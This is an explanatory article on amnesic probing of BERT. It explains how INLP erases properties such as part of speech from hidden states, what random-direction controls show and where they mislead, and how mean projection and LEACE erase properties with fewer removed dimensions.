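# Random-direction controls in amnesic probing

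## What amnesic probing is and why a drop in performance is ambiguous

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network uses a particular piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, when it performs a task. The researcher deletes that information from the vectors inside the network, runs the rest of the network on the altered vectors, and measures how much the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* and tried it on BERT, a language model from Google. Deleting anything from a vector may harm the output, so they also ran a control in which they removed randomly chosen directions.

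BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and passes them through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation. Elazar and colleagues studied the base version, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model mainly by picking 15 percent of the tokens in a text, masking most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. To make a prediction, an output layer takes a token's final hidden state and assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary.

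### Readable and used

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. A linear probe has one weight vector per class. For each class, it multiplies the hidden state's numbers by that class's weights and adds up the products to get a score, then picks the class with the highest score. On BERT's final hidden states, a linear probe gets about 92 percent of coarse part-of-speech tags right, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common tag.

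A successful probe shows that part of speech can be read from BERT's hidden states, but not that BERT relies on it to predict words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the way researchers train the model on one task and then separately train the probe on another, without involving the model's own predictions in the second step.

A probe can detect a property in a model's vectors even when that property doesn't help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the answer. A probe still predicted tense from the models' sentence vectors with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well as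 on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, still above chance.

More recent work finds the same gap in other settings. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test condition, a linear probe on the final hidden state picked out the correct answer in 73.9 percent of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) suggests that this can happen because a probe and the model's output layer may read the hidden state along different directions. Early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the output layer did not yet express it.

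In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the hidden states (a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task), yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, to nearly zero. However, further interventions showed that the depth directions help compute where the attention goes. When removing a direction leaves accuracy unchanged, this may therefore mean only that the model does not use the direction after the point of removal.

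### Projecting out a direction

To delete a property, amnesic probing relies on projection. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a probe for nouns versus verbs had the weight vector *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Take a noun with hidden state (2, 1) and a verb with hidden state (1, −2). The probe's scores are

- noun: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
- verb: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1

and the sign tells the two apart. Projecting out *w* means subtracting from each hidden state its score times *w*:

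- noun: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
- verb: (1, −2) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

Both now score exactly zero, so this probe cannot tell them apart. In matrix form, the operation is *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

A probe's nullspace is the set of all vectors that it scores as zero. In the example, the nullspace is the line through the origin and (0.8, −0.6), and the projection has moved each hidden state to the nearest point on that line. Rank is the number of linearly independent dimensions in a set of vectors, and the projection has reduced the rank of the hidden states from two to one. A probe for *k* classes has *k* weight vectors, so projecting onto its nullspace can remove up to *k* dimensions at once. The removed subspace consists of the directions that a projection eliminates.

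The noun and the verb still differ. They lie at distances 1 and 2 from the origin along the remaining line, so a new probe with a cut-off at 1.5 would separate them again. Projecting out that direction too would put both at (0, 0), which would remove part of speech along with all the other information in the vectors.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Real hidden states have far more dimensions, but they present a similar problem. After one projection, a newly trained classifier can usually still predict the property from the remaining directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Null It Out* by repeating the procedure. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows.

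1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Compute the projection onto the classifier's nullspace and apply it to the hidden states.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected hidden states and project again. Repeat until a new classifier does little better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues stopped once accuracy on held-out data came within one percentage point of that baseline.
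4. Combine the projections into a single matrix *P*. Multiplying any new hidden state by *P* then removes every direction that the classifiers found.

The combination in step 4 works because each later classifier is trained only on data from which the earlier directions have been removed. If training starts from zero weights and uses a standard convex loss, the new weight vector is a weighted sum of those data points, so it has no component along the earlier directions either. Ravfogel and colleagues proved for two-class properties that the directions from different rounds are therefore perpendicular, and that *P* projects onto the vectors that all the classifiers score as zero. Multiplying many matrices builds up rounding errors, so their code instead adds up the projections onto each classifier's own directions and takes the nullspace of the sum.

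The procedure erases the property only in the sense that linear probes can no longer detect it. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy.

INLP can remove many dimensions, partly because the number of directions grows with the number of labels. When Elazar and colleagues erased syntactic dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical relation to another word, each round listed one direction for each of the 41 labels, so 18 rounds gave 738 directions. For the start and end of phrases, which are two-class properties, the totals ranged from 22 to 52.

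The other reason is that each round removes less of the property than one might expect. The classifier in these experiments is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain that this gap depends on the points on the outside of each class, while most of the points further in don't affect it. After projecting along the resulting direction, no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but one may still separate most of the points quite well. INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, while a single projection along the difference between the class averages was enough. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also found that adding random projections after that single one reproduced INLP's overall effects on the word vectors.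 So some of what INLP does to the vectors probably has little to do with the property it is meant to erase.

The number of directions on the list also overstates the loss. In one setting, Elazar and colleagues counted 820 directions for dependency labels, but BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so the directions must overlap. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, INLP listed 738 directions, but the rank of the test data fell by only 425, from 760 to 335. That drop is still more than half the original rank.

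### From erasure to behaviour

The test treats the model as two parts, *h*, which produces a hidden state from an input *x*, and *c*, which turns that hidden state into a prediction. The researcher compares the normal output, *c*(*h*(*x*)), with the output after erasure, *c*(*Ph*(*x*)). If the hidden state comes from the last layer, *c* is only the output layer. If it comes from an earlier layer, *c* also includes all the later layers, which then process the altered vector. The researcher leaves the model's weights unchanged because the aim is to learn about the model as it is.

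Elazar and colleagues reason that if the model uses a property for its task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. If removal changes little or nothing, the property was not contributing much.

They measure the change in two ways. Word-prediction accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is the correct word. BERT starts at about 94 percent when the word itself is visible in the input, and at 57 percent when a mask hides it and the model has to work from context. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution over the vocabulary before and after erasure. In its usual form it is

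D_KL = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where *p*(*v*) is the original probability of word *v*, *q*(*v*) is its probability after erasure, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose there were only two possible words and erasure moved their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The top choice is the same, so accuracy does not move, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). On the other hand, KL divergence registers any shift, including one towards the right answer, so it cannot tell by itself whether the model got worse.

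### What a drop could mean

When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from BERT's final hidden states, with the words visible, accuracy fell from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. The obvious explanation is that BERT was using part of speech. For instance, the output layer might use it to favour "the" where a determiner belongs.

But INLP trains its classifiers to predict part-of-speech labels, and they will use any feature of the hidden state that helps, including features that only correlate with part of speech. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its syntactic function. Erasing syntactic function may therefore also remove some information about position. If the model needed that information, its performance will drop even if it made no use of syntactic function.

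Performance can also drop because of generic damage, which is the loss caused by altering the hidden state at all, whatever the concept. In the two-number example, suppose the later computation uses only the first number of each hidden state, for a purpose unrelated to nouns and verbs. The projection changes that number from 2 to 0.8 for the noun and from 1 to 1.6 for the verb, which reverses their order. Projecting out almost any other direction would also have changed these numbers. BERT's output layer learned its weights on intact hidden states, and those weights have not been adjusted for vectors that lack hundreds of dimensions. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to make classifiers fairer, they retrained the last layer after the projection for this reason. Amnesic probing omits the retraining because its purpose is to study the original model.

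The bracket models give a direct example of such damage. Sharma and colleagues removed a low-rank subspace that encoded the distance between brackets with almost no effect, while removing a random subspace of the same rank caused substantial drops in performance.

All of these causes can contribute to a single drop, and the accuracy figure alone cannot separate them. To control for the generic damage, Elazar and colleagues removed as many random directions as INLP had removed and compared the two drops. If erasing the property lowered accuracy more than the random removal did, they concluded that INLP had removed directions important to the task. Otherwise, they saw no evidence that the model used the property.

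## The random-direction control and its first results on BERT

### How the control works

The random-direction control repeats the erasure with directions unrelated to the property. In the 2021 version of their paper, Elazar and colleagues set it up as follows.

1. Count the directions that INLP listed for the property. For coarse part of speech, INLP ran for 22 rounds with 12 directions each, which makes 264.
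2. Draw the same number of random vectors, each with 768 numbers.
3. Take the nullspace of each random vector, find the vectors that lie in all of these nullspaces, and build the projection onto them. The INLP projection comes from the same calculation.
4. Apply the projection to BERT's hidden states and measure the effect on word prediction in the same way as for INLP.

If the random vectors are the columns of a matrix *R*, and no column is a weighted sum of the others, the projection is

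*P* = *I* − *R*(*R*ᵀ*R*)⁻¹*R*ᵀ

For a single vector of length 1, this equals *I* − *ww*ᵀ, the formula for projecting out one probe direction. With several vectors, the middle term corrects for any overlap between them, so the projection does not subtract the shared part twice.

Elazar and colleagues write that the random vectors come from a uniform distribution, but they do not give its range, which affects how similar the vectors' directions are. If each entry lies between −1 and 1, the vectors point in all directions and any two are usually close to perpendicular. If each entry lies between 0 and 1, every vector leans towards the vector of 768 equal positive entries. The product of two such entries averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors is about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

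Random vectors with only positive entries would still remove the intended number of dimensions, but one of those dimensions, the direction with all entries equal, would be nearly the same in every run. Removing it sets the average of each hidden state's numbers to almost zero. The control would then overstate the generic damage if BERT's output layer relies on that average more than on a typical direction, and understate it if less. This probably makes little difference when the control removes 264 directions, but it could matter more for phrase ends, where the control removed only 22.

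### The decision rule

Elazar and colleagues read a larger drop in performance after INLP than after random removal as a sign that INLP removed directions important for word prediction. They read an equal or smaller drop as no evidence that BERT uses the property. *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, made a stronger claim, concluding from similar performance in the two conditions that the property was not significant for the task. The 2021 wording is safer because the two removals can do equal damage even when the model uses the property. For example, both may have destroyed nearly everything, so their effects could not differ much, or the random directions may have carried other information that BERT needed just as much.

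### Six properties with the words visible

Elazar and colleagues worked with the uncased version of BERT-base, which ignores capital letters, and studied six properties of words:

- coarse part of speech, with 12 labels such as noun, verb and determiner
- fine-grained part of speech, with 45 labels
- syntactic dependency, with 41 labels
- named entities, with 19 labels that mark the names of people, places and so on
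- whether a phrase starts at the word
- whether a phrase ends at the word

For each property, they trained INLP on 100,000 random tokens. The labels for the first three properties came from the English part of the Universal Dependencies treebank, and the labels for the other three came from the OntoNotes collection. Because the texts differ, BERT's accuracy before any removal differs slightly. With the words visible, it was 94.12 percent for the first three properties and 94.00 percent for the others.

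In their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues altered only the final hidden state. They gave a reason for starting there in slides for a February 2021 talk: INLP removes linear information, and the output layer only multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix. If INLP were applied to an earlier layer, the layers after it could still pick up traces of the property that linear probes miss.

The results with the words visible were as follows. Accuracies are percentages.

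| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after INLP | KL, random | KL, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 8.11 | 8.53 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 4.61 | 7.63 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 0.36 | 3.21 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
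| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The number of directions varies by a factor of more than 30. For all six properties, the probes did better than always guessing the most common label. The margin was small for named entities, because most words are not names and that guess is right 86 percent of the time.

The random-removal column shows how well BERT's output layer tolerates the loss of directions. Removing 264 random directions, about a third of the space, lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points. After that the drop grew quickly, to 37.7 points with 585 directions removed and 81.8 points with 738.

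Coarse part of speech passes the test most clearly. INLP caused a loss of 32.2 points, compared with 4.5 for removing the same number of random directions, and the KL divergence was about nine times as large. Named entities show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a loss of 10.9 points against 1.4. For fine-grained part of speech, INLP caused a loss of 81.8 points, but random removal alone caused a loss of 37.7. For dependency labels, random removal did nearly as much damage as INLP, with a loss of 81.8 points against 87.1.

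Neither removal changed accuracy much for phrase boundaries. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.25 points for phrase starts and 0.14 for phrase ends, while INLP raised it by 0.21 and 0.32. Elazar and colleagues concluded that phrase boundaries are not important to BERT's predictions at this layer and even harm them slightly, and suggested that BERT may process the boundaries earlier. This conclusion goes beyond what their rule allows. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which applied amnesic probing to a different language task, also found that removing a few random directions consistently had no effect, so the control provides little information when few directions are removed.

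One of the paper's main claims is that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters to the model. Across the six properties, a small sample, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (*p* = 0.87). The number of directions removed does predict the effect. The more directions INLP removed for a property, the more accuracy BERT lost, and the losses from random removal fall in the same order. The raw drops are therefore not a reliable ranking of how much BERT relies on each property. Elazar and colleagues decline to say that dependency information matters more than part of speech, because they removed different amounts for each.

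### The same test with the words masked

When the word is visible in the input, BERT mostly has to copy it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment under conditions closer to BERT's training, masking one word at a time and leaving the rest of the sentence intact. They trained INLP again on the hidden states of the masked tokens, so the numbers of directions changed. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 56.98 percent for the first three properties and 57.71 percent for the others.

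| Property | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after INLP | KL, random | KL, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 6.10 | 7.26 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 0.45 | 3.36 |
| Named entities | 95 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
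| Phrase end | 52 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Coarse part of speech and named entities again pass clearly. Removing part of speech cost 23.7 points, against 2.4 for random directions.

The results for phrase boundaries are different when the word is masked. After INLP, accuracy was 0.57 points below the control for phrase starts and 1.08 points below for phrase ends. Applied strictly, the rule implies that BERT's final layer uses phrase boundaries when the word is masked, but gives no evidence that it does when the word is visible. These could both be true, since the two tasks differ. But the rule sets no minimum size for the difference, and the tables give only one figure per condition, so it is unclear whether a gap of one point is larger than the variation between sets of random directions.

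For dependency labels, the two conditions give identical results on both measures. Removing 820 random directions from a 768-dimensional space turns every hidden state into a vector of zeros. The output layer's scores then come only from its biases, the fixed values it adds for each word in the vocabulary, so it predicts the same word every time. The 4.67 percent accuracy is presumably how often that word is right. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 random directions in their 2025 re-run, with the words visible, accuracy also fell to exactly 4.67 percent.

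### Damage round by round

Elazar and colleagues also plotted accuracy on masked words after each round of INLP, next to the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy fell much more steeply with INLP, and they describe a consistent gap between the two curves. For properties with many labels, the curves help because they allow a comparison before the control has destroyed the hidden states. For dependency labels, the last round alone shows no difference between INLP and the control.

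A third curve was based on a test that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for ordinary probes. In that test, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words. When INLP erased the arbitrary labels, accuracy fell faster than with random directions but more slowly than with the linguistic properties.

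Elazar and colleagues argue that this is not a suitable control for amnesic probing. To erase arbitrary word labels, INLP has to remove information that separates groups of words, and BERT needs that information to predict words. But the middle curve shows that removing directions a classifier found while learning meaningless labels did more damage than removing the same number of random directions. So when INLP does more damage than the random control, this shows that it found directions that matter more than average, which is fairly easy for any procedure that trains on real hidden states.

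### What subtracting the random damage assumes

It is tempting to treat the random drop as the part of the loss due to generic damage, subtract it, and read the rest as the effect of losing the property. If *A*₀ is the accuracy before any removal, the calculation is

(*A*₀ − *A*_INLP) − (*A*₀ − *A*_random) = *A*_random − *A*_INLP

For coarse part of speech with the words visible, this gives 32.20 − 4.47 = 27.73 points.

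The subtraction assumes that INLP's directions cause the same generic damage as random ones. It also assumes that the effects of generic damage and of losing the property add up, so that losing the property lowers accuracy by the same number of points however badly the removal has already damaged the hidden states. Accuracy doesn't generally behave that way, because losing the property can't lower accuracy any further on predictions that generic damage has already made wrong.

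Suppose that losing a property always makes BERT mispredict 40 percent of the words it would otherwise get right, and that generic damage causes errors independently of this effect.

- If generic damage alone costs 5 percent of the correct predictions, accuracy falls from 94.1 to 89.4 with random removal and to 53.6 with INLP. The difference is 35.8 points.
- If generic damage alone costs 87 percent, accuracy falls to 12.2 with random removal and to 7.3 with INLP. The difference is 4.9 points.

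The property matters equally in both cases, but subtraction makes it look seven times as important in the first. The actual results for dependency labels, 12.31 and 7.05, closely resemble the second case. Measured by subtraction, removing dependency labels had an effect of 5.3 points, compared with 27.7 for coarse part of speech. Measured as a proportion, the order reverses. INLP eliminated 43 percent of the predictions that remained after random removal for dependency labels, and 31 percent for coarse part of speech. The data don't show which scale is right.

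The problem gets worse near the floor, which is the accuracy that remains when the hidden states carry no information. If the floor is 4.67 percent, INLP left dependency accuracy only 2.4 points above it, and random removal left it 7.6 points above. With so little room, the order of the two conditions can easily change, and it did in the 2025 re-run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that random directions did more damage than INLP for dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech, while the result for coarse part of speech held up. KL divergence is limited in the same way, because once the model gives the same output for every token, further removal cannot change that output. This is why the two divergences for masked dependency labels are equal.

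Subtraction can also exaggerate the effect of a property. Suppose the output layer scores the correct word 3 points above the runner-up, and that generic damage and the loss of the property each reduce this lead by 2. Neither reduction alone would change the top choice, but both together would. The random control would show no error on this word, so after subtracting we would attribute the whole error to the property.

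The decision rule depends only on which drop is larger, so it does not need the subtraction. But Elazar and colleagues used the difference to compare layers. They removed each property from one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and plotted *A*_random − *A*_INLP. For coarse part of speech, the difference peaked at 40.99 points in layer 11 when the words were visible, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 when they were masked. They took the result with visible words as evidence against an earlier hypothesis that BERT processes language as a pipeline, with part of speech handled in the lower layers.

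Two things complicate this reading. The difference can be larger where random removal leaves more accuracy, so a peak may partly reflect milder generic damage at that layer. Later layers can also rebuild what INLP erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers after it fell 6 to 13 points short of their usual accuracy. After erasure in the upper layers, the shortfall was 17 to 46 points. A small effect in an early layer may therefore mean that later layers restored the property, rather than that BERT didn't use it.

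### Which words BERT gets wrong

The kinds of errors BERT makes after erasure are better evidence than the size of the drop. If INLP had only damaged the hidden states in a general way, BERT should make roughly the same errors as after random removal. Elazar and colleagues broke down the masked results for coarse part of speech by the class of the correct word, with the following accuracies in percent.

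| Class of the correct word | Before removal | After random removal | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Punctuation | 80.71 | 81.02 | 47.03 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Adjective | 46.41 | 42.63 | 34.56 |
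| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 |
| Adverb | 39.84 | 34.11 | 23.71 |

Amnesic probing cut BERT's accuracy at predicting determiners from 82.29 to 16.64 percent, while removing random directions raised it slightly. Particles and conjunctions showed a similarly large drop. Accuracy on nouns fell by only 8.7 points, and removing random directions lowered it by 4.0 points, so almost half of that small loss could come from removing directions of any kind.

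Elazar and colleagues point out that the large losses fall on classes with a small, fixed set of words. This makes sense if BERT was using part of speech. If the missing word is a determiner, there are few candidates, and "the" is often correct. A noun could still be any of thousands of words, so the model has to rely mostly on other information and loses less when part of speech is removed.

Removing random directions causes the largest losses for pronouns (8.4 points), adverbs (5.7) and conjunctions (5.1), and almost none for determiners, particles and punctuation. The INLP losses follow a different pattern, so they are not just a larger version of the random ones.

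In a further experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased one distinction at a time, such as determiners against all other words, running INLP for 60 rounds each time. BERT's overall accuracy on masked words fell from 56.98 percent to 51.04 when they erased the determiner distinction and to 53.12 when they erased the punctuation distinction. It fell to 55.79 for nouns and 55.95 for adjectives, barely below the 56.05 to 56.49 percent that remained after random removals. Because these accuracies cover all words, erasing a distinction that concerns very common words can lower them more, but nouns are common too, and erasing the noun distinction had very little effect.

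BERT also made different kinds of mistakes after the erasure. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, it replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". To see how common such mistakes were, they ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 masked determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of predictions that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 (1.6 percent) before the erasure to 3,982 (31 percent) afterwards.

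They give no such count for random removal, but their table of accuracy by word class limits how high it could be. After random removal, BERT still got 83.5 percent of determiners, 81.0 percent of punctuation marks and 72.9 percent of conjunctions right, so it got at most about 27 percent wrong in any of these classes. Unless the tagger mislabelled many correct predictions, random removal cannot have turned 31 percent of these words into nouns and verbs.

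A model without information about which part of speech belongs in a gap would make this sort of mistake. However, determiners and conjunctions are also among the most frequent words in English, and "rotate" is much rarer than "and". If INLP had removed information about word frequency along with part of speech, BERT might have made many of the same errors, and removing random directions would probably not reproduce them.

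## Erasing fewer dimensions: mean projection and LEACE compared with random subspaces

INLP's results for dependency labels are hard to interpret because removing hundreds of directions of any kind ruins BERT's hidden states. If researchers could erase a property by removing only a few dimensions, removing the same number of random ones would do little harm. A large drop in performance after erasing the property would then have to come from which directions they removed rather than how many.

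*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much the number of removed directions can matter. Jiang trained a small transformer with 128-dimensional hidden states to track how deeply brackets were nested, then removed directions after its first layer. The model lost 83 percent of its accuracy above chance when 32 INLP directions were removed, compared with 4 percent for 32 random ones. With 100 directions, the losses were 93 and 59 percent, so the gap fell from 79 points to 35 for the same model and property. The harm also depends on the task. When Jiang's models had to compute whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, they lost at most 2.4 percent after between 66 and 100 random directions were removed.

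Stopping INLP early removes fewer directions but leaves the property readable. Even after Jiang removed 100 directions from the bracket model, a new probe got the depth right 31 percent of the time, against 9 percent by chance. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this trade-off. Both prevent linear probes from recovering the property while removing fewer dimensions than the property has classes.

### Mean projection

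For a property with two classes, mean projection takes the difference between the average hidden states of the classes,

*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₂

and projects it out. The two averages then coincide. With more classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compute one direction per class, which is the mean of that class minus the mean of all the others together:

*wᵢ* = *μᵢ* − *μ*_rest

They project out all of these directions in one step. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels and therefore 12 directions, compared with the 240 or more listed for INLP. One of the 12 is redundant because the class means average out to the overall mean, which makes a suitably weighted sum of the *wᵢ* zero. In general, *k* classes give at most *k* − 1 independent directions.

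Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection disturbs word vectors less than INLP does. They compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after erasing gender. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43.

### Why equal class means defeat linear probes

Mean projection began as a heuristic. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that it works as intended. The paper showed that no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best probe that ignores its input if and only if all the class means coincide. The result covers every convex loss, including those usually used to train linear probes.

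The proof has two halves.

- Suppose the class means coincide. A linear probe's average output for a class is its output at the class mean, and under a convex loss the average loss over the class is at least the loss of that average output. So the probe can do no better than if every hidden state were replaced by its class mean. But then all the hidden states would be identical, and the probe might as well ignore them.
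- Now suppose that one class mean differs from the mean of the rest. Start with the best probe that ignores its input and give it a small weight along the difference. Under cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, this lowers the average loss, so the probe has learned something about the label.

For a two-class property, neutralising the difference between the means is therefore both necessary and sufficient. EleutherAI, the research group where part of this work was done, makes this point in a blog post.

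The theorem is about a probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose hidden states are single numbers, nine nouns lie at 0 and one at 10, and all ten verbs lie at 1. Both means are 1, so training a probe with a convex loss gains nothing over ignoring the input. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 19 of the 20 words correctly. The example shows how a few outliers can make mean projection ineffective, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues warned, even though it meets the theorem's condition. The means also match exactly only on the data used to compute them, so a probe may find small differences on new text.

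### The LEACE formula

The theorem leaves a lot of freedom. An eraser multiplies each hidden state by a matrix and may add a constant vector. It defeats linear probes if and only if the matrix sends every difference between class means to zero, and many matrices do that. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance between the old vector and the new one. The solution is

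*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average hidden state. The formula works as follows.

1. Subtract the average from the hidden state *x*.
2. Multiply by *W*, the whitening matrix. It rescales and mixes the numbers so that they have equal variance and no correlation with each other.
3. Apply *Q*, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in the span of the whitened class-mean differences.
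4. Undo the whitening with *W*⁺, the (pseudo)inverse of *W*.
5. Subtract the result from *x*.

The class-mean differences span at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so LEACE removes no more dimensions than mean projection does. The two methods differ in where the vectors end up. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common points in two dimensions, which we can treat as two nouns and two verbs.

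| | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Noun | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Verb | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Verb | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The noun mean is (0, 1) and the verb mean is (0, −1), so the means differ only in the second number. Mean projection sets that number to zero, while LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first number. Both methods make the nouns and verbs indistinguishable, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

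Both methods subtract a multiple of (0, 1), but they compute the amount differently. Mean projection subtracts the whole second number. LEACE subtracts the second number minus the first, which in this example is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. It leaves the rest of the second number in place because that part can be predicted from the first number and carries no information about the label. LEACE is therefore an oblique projection. It moves points vertically onto a diagonal line, whereas mean projection moves each point to the nearest point on a horizontal line.

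### The 2025 re-run on BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE in Elazar and colleagues' set-up. They covered dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech, but left out named entities and phrase boundaries because they could not obtain the data. They measured word prediction on 1,700 sentences (about 47,000 tokens).

They first checked whether a new probe could still predict each property after erasure. With the words visible, probes started at accuracies of 77 to 92 percent. After mean projection, they scored 14.3 percent on dependency labels, 16.7 percent on fine part-of-speech tags and 24.1 percent on coarse ones. In the same order, the scores were 14.3, 16.3 and 25.9 percent after LEACE, and 9.7, 10.8 and 33.9 percent after INLP. Always guessing the most common label would score 11.4, 13.2 and 31.8 percent. All three methods therefore removed most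 of what linear probes could use.

With the words visible, the random controls removed 779, 765 and 240 directions to match INLP, and 41, 45 and 12 to match both mean projection and LEACE. Before any removal, word-prediction accuracy was 94.12% with the words visible and 56.98% with the words masked.

| Property | INLP | Random, INLP count | Mean projection | Random, mean projection count | LEACE | Random, LEACE count |
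|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, visible | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech, visible | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech, visible | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Dependency, masked | 16.96 | 9.24 | 44.61 | 56.70 | 48.20 | 56.54 |
| Fine part of speech, masked | 13.94 | 4.67 | 34.20 | 56.69 | 37.60 | 56.58 |
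| Coarse part of speech, masked | 33.29 | 54.29 | 48.56 | 56.87 | 50.44 | 56.74 |

INLP fails the control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, whether the words are visible or masked. This is probably because INLP's directions overlap and random ones hardly do, so INLP removes fewer dimensions for the same number of directions. Removing 765 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves only three dimensions.

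In all six comparisons with mean projection and LEACE, removing a random subspace lowers performance by less than half a point, while erasing the property lowers it by between 3.9 and 28.7 points. There is almost no generic damage to subtract, so the problems with subtraction and with the floor largely disappear.

Methods that erase fewer directions also make the experiment easier to repeat. For fine part of speech, INLP needed 585 directions in the original experiment and 765 in the re-run, and accuracy after the random control fell from 56 percent in the original to about 5 percent in the re-run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP's training, such as the starting weights. The control has to remove as many directions as INLP, so it also varies between runs. The number of directions mean projection removes depends only on the number of labels.

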